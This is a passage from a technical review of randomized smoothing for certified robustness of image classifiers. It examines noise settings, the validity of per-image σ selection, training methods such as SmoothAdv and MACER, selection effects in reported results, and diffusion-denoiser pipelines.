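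The headline table also contains what must be a misprint. It lists σ = 0.50 as the best setting at r = 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy, but the full table attributes the 19% to σ = 1.00. With σ = 0.50 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is about 1.9, so a team using that setting would get zero certified accuracy at r = 2.0.

### Training at one noise level and certifying at another

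The certificate is valid for any base classifier, so the training noise affects only how many images a team can certify. Cohen and colleagues give a short argument for making it equal to the smoothing noise. Ideally, training would maximise the sum over all training images of

log P(f(x + ε) = c)

where c is the correct label and ε is the smoothing noise. This probability only counts right and wrong answers, so it gives training no gradient to follow. Cohen and colleagues replace the count with the probability that the network itself assigns to c, averaged over the noise. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The average of the logarithm is the ordinary cross-entropy objective on noisy images, with its sign reversed. Ordinary training on noisy images therefore raises a lower bound on approximately the right quantity, provided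 that the noise has the same distribution as ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and its noisy copies all lie at nearly the same distance from it, about 55σ. That distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. It is about 14 at σ = 0.25 and about 28 at σ = 0.50, so a network trained at 0.25 has never processed images as noisy as those it must classify at 0.50. The network may still generalise to them, so the effect of the mismatch on certified accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

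Cohen and colleagues fixed the smoothing noise at 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two differed, and too little training noise seemed to reduce it more than too much. They plotted the results as curves without tabulating them, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

Later measurements mostly agree. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) varied the training noise and the smoothing noise separately for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with SmoothAdv. The average certified radius (ACR) was highest when the two noise levels were equal or close.

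*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the training noise at 0.50 and varied the smoothing noise. It used a small network with four convolutional layers and only 1,000 noisy copies per image. No single smoothing noise was best at every radius. Lower values gave higher accuracy but certified smaller radii. This is consistent with the 2019 result, which concerns the best training noise for a given σ. Certifying a trained network with less noise than it was trained on may therefore improve accuracy at small radii.

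Hase and colleagues also trained one network with noise levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. They concluded that it could replace the separate networks trained at fixed levels of 0.37 and above. However, they based this conclusion on accuracy under a particular attack, which can overstate robustness.

*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) disputes the usual practice more directly, arguing that certifying at the training noise significantly underestimates what smoothing can achieve. Its alternative, Auto-Noise, picks a smoothing noise for each image from a fixed set. This creates a problem with the guarantee, which is explained in the section on per-image noise below. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also treats the training and certification noise levels as separate parameters, and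 says that the habit of matching them comes from general intuition.

The training and certification programs have separate noise settings, so the main risk in a re-run is accidentally giving them different values. If weights trained at σ = 0.25 are certified at σ = 0.50, the program still returns valid radii, and the only sign of the mistake is low certified accuracy.

### Why σ depends on image resolution

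The same σ disturbs a large image less than a small one. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels into one shrinks an image but leaves its visible content largely intact. The noise in each new pixel is the average of four independent values with standard deviation σ, so its standard deviation is σ/2.

Cohen and colleagues formalize this. They convert a smoothed classifier for small images with noise σ into one for images twice as wide and high. The new classifier adds noise 2σ to the larger image, averages each 2×2 block and passes the result to the original base classifier. The base classifier receives the same distribution of inputs as before, so p_A is unchanged, but the radius doubles because the smoothing noise has doubled.

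A radius of 1.0 in the large image covers the same visible change as a radius of 0.5 in the small one. Copying a perturbation from the small image into every pixel of the matching 2×2 blocks quadruples the sum of squared changes, which doubles the ℓ2 norm.

ImageNet networks commonly take images 224 pixels wide, seven times the width of a CIFAR-10 image. By the averaging argument, σ = 0.50 on ImageNet corresponds to about 0.07 at CIFAR-10 resolution. This helps explain why Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at r = 0.5 but only 43% of CIFAR-10 images, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks.

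The order of resizing and adding noise matters for the same reason. If a team adds noise to 64×64 images and then averages them down to 32×32, its network receives half the stated noise, and the radius applies to the 64×64 image. If it shrinks the images first, the network receives all the noise, and the radius applies to the 32×32 image. The team could truthfully report σ = 0.50 in either case. Other resizing methods weight neighbouring pixels differently, so they do not always halve the noise exactly. The units of σ also depend on whether the team adds noise before or after standardising the colour channels.

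### Choosing the noise separately for each image

An image far from any class boundary can tolerate a lot of noise and gain a large radius, while one near a boundary may need a small σ to be classified correctly. Alfarra and colleagues (2020), Eiras and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore searched for the σ that gave each test image the largest radius. They then applied the standard formula and reported large gains.

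Súkeník and colleagues showed that the standard certified radii are not valid when a search picks σ separately for each image. The standard proof holds only if the classifier uses the same σ on the original image and the altered one. Running the search again on the altered image may give a different σ, and the classifier may then return a different class.

Their counterexample uses a base classifier in two dimensions that returns class 1 within distance 1 of the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius keeps growing with σ, so a long enough search certifies class 0 within a radius well above 50. That ball contains the origin, but a search at the origin that starts from σ = 0.25 moves to a smaller σ, and the smoothed classifier returns class 1 there.

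A valid certificate can allow σ to vary between nearby images, but only very slightly. For CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.999, Súkeník and colleagues proved that no certificate of this type is possible if the altered image's σ is less than 95.3% of the original's. For ImageNet the threshold is 99.4%. This is again because noisy copies lie within a narrow range of distances from the image. On CIFAR-10, a 5% change in σ shifts those distances by about four standard deviations, so the two sets of copies barely overlap, and the base classifier's labels for one set provide almost no information about its labels for the other.

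A second team could run the code from the three papers and get the same percentages, but those percentages would not be certified accuracies. The same objection applies to Auto-Noise unless its choice of σ provably stays the same around each image.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a later version. Their revised method stores the certified ball of every test image it has processed, assigns the ball's class to any later image inside it, and shrinks new balls that would overlap old ones. Wang and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed a method that also stores regions, each with a constant σ. The results then depend on the order of the test images, and two devices that have processed different images can disagree. Súkeník and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would report the worst result over all orderings.

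Súkeník and colleagues also built a valid version, in which σ changes by at most about 1% or 2% per unit of distance between images. It beat constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because it certified some images beyond the usual cap, but was generally worse at σ = 0.50. Over eight runs on CIFAR-10, it made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on unaltered images.

Hase and colleagues trained a second network to select σ and bounded how far an attacker could shift its choice. Their certified results beat those for constant noise only when they assumed that the attacker did not attack the selector. When the selector was also under attack, the results were close to those for constant noise for small perturbations and could be worse for larger ones. These figures are approximate because the team checked only three values within the range of σ that an attacker could cause.

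### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, keep the guarantee by certifying the choice of σ as well as the class. They prove that the standard radius remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, which excludes the case that limited Súkeník and colleagues, where nearby images have different σ. They also formalise their proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

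The method works as follows for each image:

1. A first network, the estimator, classifies noisy copies of the image into a few candidate noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its own smoothing noise is fixed.
2. CERTIFY gives a radius within which the estimator's choice cannot change.
3. A second network classifies copies with the chosen noise, and CERTIFY gives a radius for the class.
4. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

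If the choice of σ is certified to a radius of 0.6 and the class to 0.9, the final radius is 0.6. Each certificate gets half of the allowed error probability α, so the chance that either is wrong is at most α. Splitting α lowers the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example with σ = 1.0.

The tables below give certified accuracy in per cent, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. All methods use a pretrained denoiser before the classifier. Multiscale, by Jeong and Shin (2024), tries several noise levels and keeps the largest that certifies the image. "Fine-tuned" means that the classifier was trained further on the noise levels the estimator chose. Multiscale fine-tunes its denoiser instead.

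| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

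| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, same classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun, Mao and Vechev report gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at r = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At r = 2.0, the dual method is 8.2 percentage points behind Multiscale.

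The dual method compares less favourably with fixed noise. On ImageNet, the best fixed σ beats the fine-tuned dual method at every listed radius, although the fixed-noise classifier had no fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, fixed noise at σ = 0.5 beats it at every listed radius up to 1.25. However, the dual method provides a single classifier that works at both small and large radii, and no fixed σ in these tables does this as well.

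A reproduction also needs to use the same set of candidate noise levels. With an untuned classifier on CIFAR-10, removing 1.0 from the standard set raised certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 41.3% to 48.4%, but left no inputs certified at r = 1.75 or above. Adding 0.75 to the three standard candidates instead lowered certified accuracy at r = 0.5 to 35.0%. The paper gives two values for the standard set at r = 0, 68.34% in one table and 69.34% in another, although the tables agree at every other radius they share.

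Retraining with the method on CIFAR-10 takes about 20 hours on one graphics card. On ImageNet, finding the best σ for every training image took about 42 hours on 128 cards, or roughly 5,400 card-hours. Many teams don't have the hardware to repeat the full training at that scale.

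## Training choices beyond the noise level

Two networks trained at the same noise level can have very different certified accuracy, because training has many other settings. Even the simplest method, which only adds Gaussian noise to the training images, has no agreed baseline. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 42% of images at r = 0.5, while Sun and colleagues certified 50.0% with nominally the same method. That gap is about 8 percentage points, whereas a repeat of a published result typically differs by half a point.

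### The Gaussian baseline

The two teams are known to differ in the number of noisy copies of each image used per training step (m). Cohen and colleagues used one, while Sun and colleagues used four and averaged the loss over them, which gives a steadier estimate of how to change the weights. Over 150 epochs, or passes over the training set, the network trains on 150 noisy versions of each image with m = 1 and 600 with m = 4. Training with m = 4 therefore takes about four times as much computation for the same number of epochs.

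The table lists certified accuracy in per cent for networks trained without any robustness term.

| Source | σ | m | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 1 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | – |
| Zhai and colleagues, 2019 weights | 0.25 | 1 | 75 | 60 | 43 | 26 | 0.416 |
| Zhai and colleagues, own training | 0.25 | 16 | 82 | 67 | 51 | 32 | 0.488 |
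| Sun and colleagues | 0.25 | 4 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0.486 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.50 | 1 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | – |
| Zhai and colleagues, 2019 weights | 0.50 | 1 | 65 | 54 | 41 | 32 | 0.491 |
| Zhai and colleagues, own training | 0.50 | 16 | 69 | 56 | 44 | 31 | 0.515 |
| Sun and colleagues, main table | 0.50 | 4 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 0.562 |
| Sun and colleagues, ablation | 0.50 | Unclear | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 0.525 |

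The last two rows both come from Sun and colleagues, who report the Gaussian baseline in their main table and again in an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method one at a time. The rows for σ = 0.25 and 1.0 are identical in both, but at σ = 0.5 the ACR is 0.562 in one and 0.525 in the other. The accuracies in the second row match those of Cohen and colleagues at all seven radii, allowing for rounding. That row most likely belongs to a network trained with one noise copy, though Sun and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

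If m explains these gaps, comparing newer training methods with the 2019 baseline overstates their advantage, because those methods use several copies. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, CAT-RS reaches 58.8%, which is 16.8 points above the 2019 figure but only 8.8 above the four-copy baseline, so extra copies alone would account for almost half the apparent gain. At σ = 0.5, the ACR rises from 0.525 to 0.562 with four copies and to 0.757 with CAT-RS, so the copies would account for only about 16% of the gain.

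Zhai and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. They trained MACER with its robustness term switched off, which leaves a classification loss over 16 noisy copies of each input. This version achieved about half of MACER's total ACR gain over the 2019 weights at σ = 0.25 and a tenth at σ = 0.5.

Neither paper isolates the effect of m. The stripped-down MACER networks apparently trained for 440 epochs, with a different learning rate, and their loss averages the network's probabilities over the copies before taking the logarithm. The length of the 2019 training is also unclear. Zhai and colleagues list 150 epochs for it, but Salman and colleagues, who trained for 150, write that they changed the number of epochs for CIFAR-10. Training with one, two, four and eight copies would test m directly. Zhai and colleagues timed Gaussian training with one copy at 1.3 hours on one graphics card, so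 the four runs should take about 20 hours, plus certification.

### What the five methods add to the loss

#### SmoothAdv

SmoothAdv trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier. For each training image, the procedure of Salman and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Draw m noise patterns.
2. Alter the image in several small steps, each of which lowers the probability of the correct class averaged over the m noisy copies. Keep the total change within a set attack size.
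3. Add the same m noise patterns to the altered image and train on the results with the usual cross-entropy loss.

The order of operations in step 2 is easy to get wrong: the probabilities are averaged before the logarithm is taken, and the attack maximises the negative of the result. If the logarithms are averaged instead, the attack looks for an image that fools the base classifier under noise, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective. The two calculations are identical with one noise copy (m = 1), so a mistake would show up only with larger m.

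A re-implementation has to match m and the attack's type, size and number of steps. Salman and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) and decoupled direction and norm (DDN). PGD takes steps of fixed length, equal to twice the attack size divided by the number of steps. DDN searches for the closest image that the classifier gets wrong. Training also has a warm-up, in which the attack size grows from zero over the first ten epochs.

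These settings greatly affect certified accuracy. The networks below were all trained at σ = 0.5 with ten attack steps and one noise copy. Entries are certified accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Attack size | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.25 | 67 | 45 | 26 | 13 |
| PGD | 2.0 | 64 | 45 | 29 | 16 |
| DDN | 0.25 | 62 | 44 | 27 | 14 |
| DDN | 0.5 | 63 | 45 | 31 | 19 |
| DDN | 1.0 | 55 | 45 | 33 | 24 |
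| DDN | 2.0 | 49 | 42 | 35 | 26 |

At an attack size of 2.0, switching from PGD to DDN lowers certified accuracy by 15 points at r = 0 and raises it by 10 points at r = 1.5. A paper could label all six networks "SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5".

#### MACER

MACER needs no attack. It estimates the certified radius during training and penalises the network when the radius is too small. Write z_A for the probability that the network gives the correct class, averaged over the noise copies, and z_B for the highest average probability of any other class. The loss of Zhai and colleagues for one image is

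−log z_A + (λσ/2) × max(γ − [Φ⁻¹(z_A) − Φ⁻¹(z_B)], 0)

The first term rewards correct classification. The second applies only to images that the averaged prediction classifies correctly. The expression in its square brackets, multiplied by σ/2, is the two-probability form of the certified radius. λ sets the weight on robustness.

The limit γ stops the reward once the radius is large enough. Without it, training would become unstable, because Φ⁻¹ gets steeper as a probability approaches 1. The published value, γ = 8, corresponds to a radius of 4σ, just above 3.8σ, the largest radius CERTIFY can return with 100,000 copies. Setting β = 16 sharpens the probabilities in the second term so that they are closer to the right-or-wrong counts used in certification.

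Zhai and colleagues set λ to 12 at σ = 0.25 and to 4 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1.0 they started with λ = 0 and switched to 12 after lowering the learning rate. They then varied one setting at a time. The ACRs below are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with λ = 12 in every row except the one where λ is varied.

| Setting | Values tried | ACR, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Noise copies (m) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.306, 0.589, 0.665, 0.699, 0.712 |
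| λ | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.515, 0.662, 0.709, 0.726, 0.700, 0.711 |
| γ | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 | 0.549, 0.676, 0.706, 0.712, 0.707, 0.712, 0.634, 0.695 |
| β | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 0.696, 0.719, 0.703, 0.713, 0.712, 0.705, 0.579 |

Cutting m to 1 to save time gives an ACR of 0.306, far below plain Gaussian training, and only 36% accuracy at r = 0, because one copy is too few to estimate a radius. Moderate changes to the other settings do little harm, but the results are uneven. Raising γ from 12 to 14 lowers the ACR by 0.078, and raising it to 16 recovers most of the drop. There is no reason in the loss function to expect such a dip, so it may reflect one bad training run.

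#### Consistency

Jeong and Shin add a single term to Gaussian training. For each image, they average the network's predicted probabilities over m noisy copies and penalise each copy's prediction for departing from that average. The only new settings are m and the term's weight, λ. They set m to 2, which they found sufficient, so the method takes much less compute than SmoothAdv or MACER.

Jeong and Shin define the penalty as a cross-entropy and remark that it vanishes when m = 1. However, the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself equals its entropy, which is zero only when the prediction is completely confident. The remark would be true of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which subtracts the entropy. The two versions train the network differently because the cross-entropy also pushes it towards confident predictions. Jeong and Shin report that both improve certified robustness, but the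 cross-entropy version does better.

Adding the term to another method, SmoothAdv, raised the best ACR on CIFAR-10 from 0.785 to 0.799, but reproducing this result requires matching the settings of both.

#### SmoothMix

SmoothMix starts from the observation that smoothed classifiers are often overconfident about images that lie between a training image and an adversarial version of it. Jeong and colleagues search for the adversarial version without limiting its distance from the original, then train on blends of the two images. As the adversarial image's share of a blend grows, the blend's label shifts from the correct class towards equal probability for every class.

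A weight, η, balances this loss against ordinary Gaussian training. The re-implementer also has to match m, the search settings and the optional replacement of the clean training image with the image reached after the first step of the search. This replacement increases robustness but lowers accuracy at r = 0. At σ = 0.5, a re-run without it would make SmoothMix look no better than Consistency.

#### CAT-RS

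CAT-RS, from Jeong and colleagues, treats training images differently according to how reliably the network classifies them under noise. Each image goes through these steps.

1. Classify M noisy copies and record the share that the network gets right.
2. Draw a random number K, the number of successes in M trials at that success rate. If K is zero, use one instead.
3. Train on the K copies with the smallest losses and ignore the others.
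4. If K equals M, also search near each noise pattern for a worse one, and add the largest loss found, multiplied by a weight λ.

Suppose M is 4 and the network classifies three of an image's four copies correctly. There is then a 0.75⁴, or about 32%, chance that K equals 4 and triggers the search for worse noise. If the network classifies all four copies correctly, the search always runs.

The loss in step 4 compares the network's prediction with a soft label, a set of class probabilities instead of a single correct answer. Jeong and colleagues take these labels from a second network trained beforehand on Gaussian noise, so retraining CAT-RS means training two networks, and the label network has its own noise level. Reproducing the search also requires matching its maximum distance and number of steps. After the search, the code rescales the noise to its original mean and standard deviation.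 The paper also reports that a simpler soft label, the average prediction over the noise copies, still works.

#### Schedules

Training length and learning rate also differ between methods. The last column gives the training time in hours that Zhai and colleagues measured on one graphics card at σ = 0.25.

| Method, on CIFAR-10 | m | Epochs | Learning rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 1 to 8 | 150 | 0.1, divided by 10 every 50 epochs | 83 (m = 8, ten steps) |
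| MACER | 16 | 440 | 0.01, divided by 10 at epochs 200 and 400 | 62 |

MACER's longer training schedule accounts for about 0.01 to 0.03 of its ACR. Jeong and Shin write that they follow the training details of both Cohen et al. and Salman et al., so the number of epochs is unclear if those two differ. The training descriptions for SmoothAdv and MACER include no rule for choosing among weights saved at different epochs, so a team reproducing the results would presumably certify the final weights.

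### Selection behind SmoothAdv's headline results

The best-known SmoothAdv figures combine results from different networks. Salman and colleagues trained networks over a grid of settings and reported the highest certified accuracy at each radius. The CIFAR-10 grid covered four values of m, four noise levels, four attack sizes, two types of attack and five step counts. This gives 640 combinations, or 160 per noise level, while the 2019 baseline used four networks in total.

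Zhai and colleagues needed one SmoothAdv network per noise level for their comparison, so they picked the released network with the highest ACR at each level. Their measurements show how far even these strong individual networks fall below the headline row. Entries are certified accuracy in per cent.

| Network | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline row | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 | 16 |
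| Best ACR at σ = 0.25 | 67 | 57 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best ACR at σ = 0.50 | 46 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Best ACR at σ = 1.00 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 25 | 19 | 17 |

The σ = 0.50 network matches the headline row from r = 1.0 to 1.5 but trails it by 27 points at r = 0.25.

For SmoothAdv at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues report 65.3% accuracy at r = 0 and an ACR of 0.684, while the network Zhai and colleagues chose has 50% accuracy and an ACR of 0.709. The 15-point difference in accuracy is far too large to come from the test images, so the two papers evidently use the same label for different networks.

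#### Choosing on the test images

Picking the best of many networks also inflates the result when the choice and the final score use the same images. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and chance moves each measured accuracy by a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will average about 1.9 points above the true accuracy. Retraining with that setting would, on average, give the true accuracy. The real networks share test images, so their errors are not independent and the exact inflation is unknown, but any inflation favours the larger grid.

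Salman and colleagues state that they certified the full CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. They describe no separate set of images for choosing the winners. They may also have certified fewer CIFAR-10 images than they state. The detailed tables in the full version of the SmoothAdv paper give the networks of Cohen and colleagues accuracies of 81, 75, 65 and 47% at r = 0 for the four noise levels. The first three are one or two points below what Cohen and colleagues reported on the full test set. All four match, after rounding, the accuracies that Súkeník and colleagues measured, apparently on 500 images.

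The detailed tables may therefore be based on 500 images. The computing time also suggests this. At the 2019 speed, certifying 640 networks on all 10,000 images would take about three years on one graphics card, compared with roughly eight weeks for 500 images each. Choosing the best networks using 500 images would inflate their reported accuracies more than using all 10,000, because each accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points instead of 0.5.

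The headline and detailed tables also give different baseline accuracies. At r = 2.25, the conference version lists 4% for Cohen and colleagues, but the detailed tables list 8% for their σ = 1.00 network. SmoothAdv's 16% is four times the first figure and twice the second. On ImageNet, where the grid had 24 combinations, the headline accuracies at r = 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 are 45, 38, 28 and 26%, but the best entries in the detailed table are 43, 37, 27 and 25%. A reader therefore cannot reproduce the headline row by selecting the best entries from the published table.

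None of this changes the main finding that SmoothAdv beats one-copy Gaussian training at medium and large radii. At σ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the network chosen by Zhai and colleagues certifies 29% of images, compared with 9% for the 2019 network. Selection could not plausibly produce that 20-point gap, though it could easily produce the one- or two-point differences between later methods and the headline row.

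#### Pretraining and extra images

Salman and colleagues also report results for models trained on more data. They pretrained 16 networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels, then fine-tuned each on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at a low learning rate. In a second experiment, they added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to predict their labels.

| Training data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
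|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| With pretraining | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| With unlabelled images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| With both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

Extra data adds four to eight points up to r = 0.75 and almost nothing beyond. These rows again show the best network at each radius. A comparison at small radii has to state which row it uses, because the choice affects the result more than most changes to the loss do. The 500,000 extra images were not public when the paper appeared, and Salman and colleagues obtained them from another research team, so outsiders could not reproduce that row at first.

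### How far one setting can move a tuned method

Sun and colleagues report in unusual detail how their method responds to its settings. They built it to show that training mainly on easy images is enough to reach a high ACR. It begins as Gaussian training with four noisy copies of each image. At a chosen epoch, it permanently discards every training image that the network classifies correctly on less than a set share of noisy copies. From then on, it samples images with larger estimated radii more often. It also changes the noise in small steps, keeping its overall size fixed, until the network makes a mistake or a step limit is reached.

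The table shows what happens on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 when only the discard epoch changes. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Discard epoch | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.738 | 58.0 | 48.3 | 38.1 | 27.5 |
| 70 | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| 90 | 0.751 | 60.1 | 49.6 | 38.6 | 27.5 |
| 110 | 0.746 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 27.2 |
| 130 | 0.738 | 61.4 | 50.2 | 37.5 | 25.5 |

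The range of 0.022 is about as large as the margins between published methods. With the discard epoch at 50 or 130, the method of Sun and colleagues would tie with SmoothMix instead of narrowly beating CAT-RS. Random variation between training runs has a standard deviation of about 0.001 at this noise level, which is much too small to explain the range.

The step size used to alter the noise matters more. Doubling it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the ACR from 0.760 to 0.703, which is below Consistency's ACR. The best settings also change with the noise level. The published step limit is 3 at σ = 0.25, 6 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 1.0, so a team cannot safely reuse one σ's configuration at another.

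Sun and colleagues report four ablations for these settings, and their main table uses the value with the highest ACR from each. They do not describe a separate validation set, so they may have chosen these values using test results. Such tuning could account for all of the 0.003 lead over CAT-RS at σ = 0.5, but the 0.029 lead at σ = 1.0 is harder to explain this way.

The uncertain Gaussian baseline also affects this method's ablation. Discarding hard images, with no other change, gives an ACR of 0.627 at σ = 0.5. That is a gain of 0.102 over the 0.525 printed in the same table, but 0.065 over the four-copy baseline of 0.562.

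## Pipelines built on pretrained denoisers

All the training methods above teach a network to classify noisy images. Since 2022, many of the highest certified accuracies have come from a two-part base classifier, in which one network removes the noise and a second, ordinary network classifies the result. A team can download both networks already trained, but papers that name the same two networks often report different scores.

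*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the approach with custom-trained denoisers, which did not match the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced these with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. The certificate stays the same because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier.

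### From a noisy image to a label

A diffusion model trains on images with many different amounts of noise. At timestep t, it receives

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

and learns to recover the clean image x. Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α_t falls from about 1 towards 0 as t increases. Randomized smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so Carlini and colleagues convert one form into the other:

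1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t, so that it has the form the model expects at that timestep.
4. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
5. Classify the estimate with the ordinary network.

Step 2 must account for the pixel scale. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 becomes 0.5 on their scale. Matching the noise levels then gives α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. Multiplying by √0.8, or 0.894, shrinks the noise from 0.5 to 0.447, which equals √(1 − 0.8) as required.

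For this step, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts (2σ)² in the formula, while Carlini and colleagues use σ² and halve the certified radius at the end. Both are correct if σ is in the units each formula assumes. But entering 0.25 when the noise is really 0.5 would give α_t = 0.94, and the scaled image would contain twice as much noise as the denoiser was trained to remove at that timestep.

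### What determines the score

The table shows how the classifier and its training affect the CIFAR-10 results of Carlini and colleagues. The Wide-ResNet was trained only on CIFAR-10, while the ViT, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, was first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. "Tuned" means further training on denoised CIFAR-10 images. Each entry is the certified accuracy, in per cent, at the best σ for that radius.

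| Classifier | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, tuned | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, tuned | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Tuning adds 8 to 10 points to the Wide-ResNet from r = 0.5 to 1.0, enough to overtake the untuned ViT without any outside images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) explains why tuning helps. If the denoiser estimates the noise as ε̂, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̂), the clean image plus a leftover error. An ordinary classifier has never trained on images with such errors.

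*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes the whole ViT on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it freezes most of the network and trains a small set of added weights. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) drops the denoiser and directly adapts a large pretrained classifier to noisy images.

The range of noise a denoiser is trained on also affects accuracy. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how well an untuned ViT classified the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, the ViT's accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. This may partly explain why the earlier custom denoisers did worse.

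Diffusion models normally generate an image in many steps, adding a little fresh noise after each one. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better for smoothing, because repeated steps introduce sharp details that can belong to another class. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids this problem. At σ = 0.5, it raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on noisy images from 64.0% to 73.0%, and the ViT's from 71.6% to 73.1%. However, it runs the denoiser 35 times per image, and they did not report certified accuracies for it.

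*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random steps but takes a vote. It denoises each noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each time, and classifies all 40 results. The most common label counts as the base classifier's single answer for that copy. Using more steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that, on 250 ImageNet images, going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, both for DensePure and for the paper's own method.

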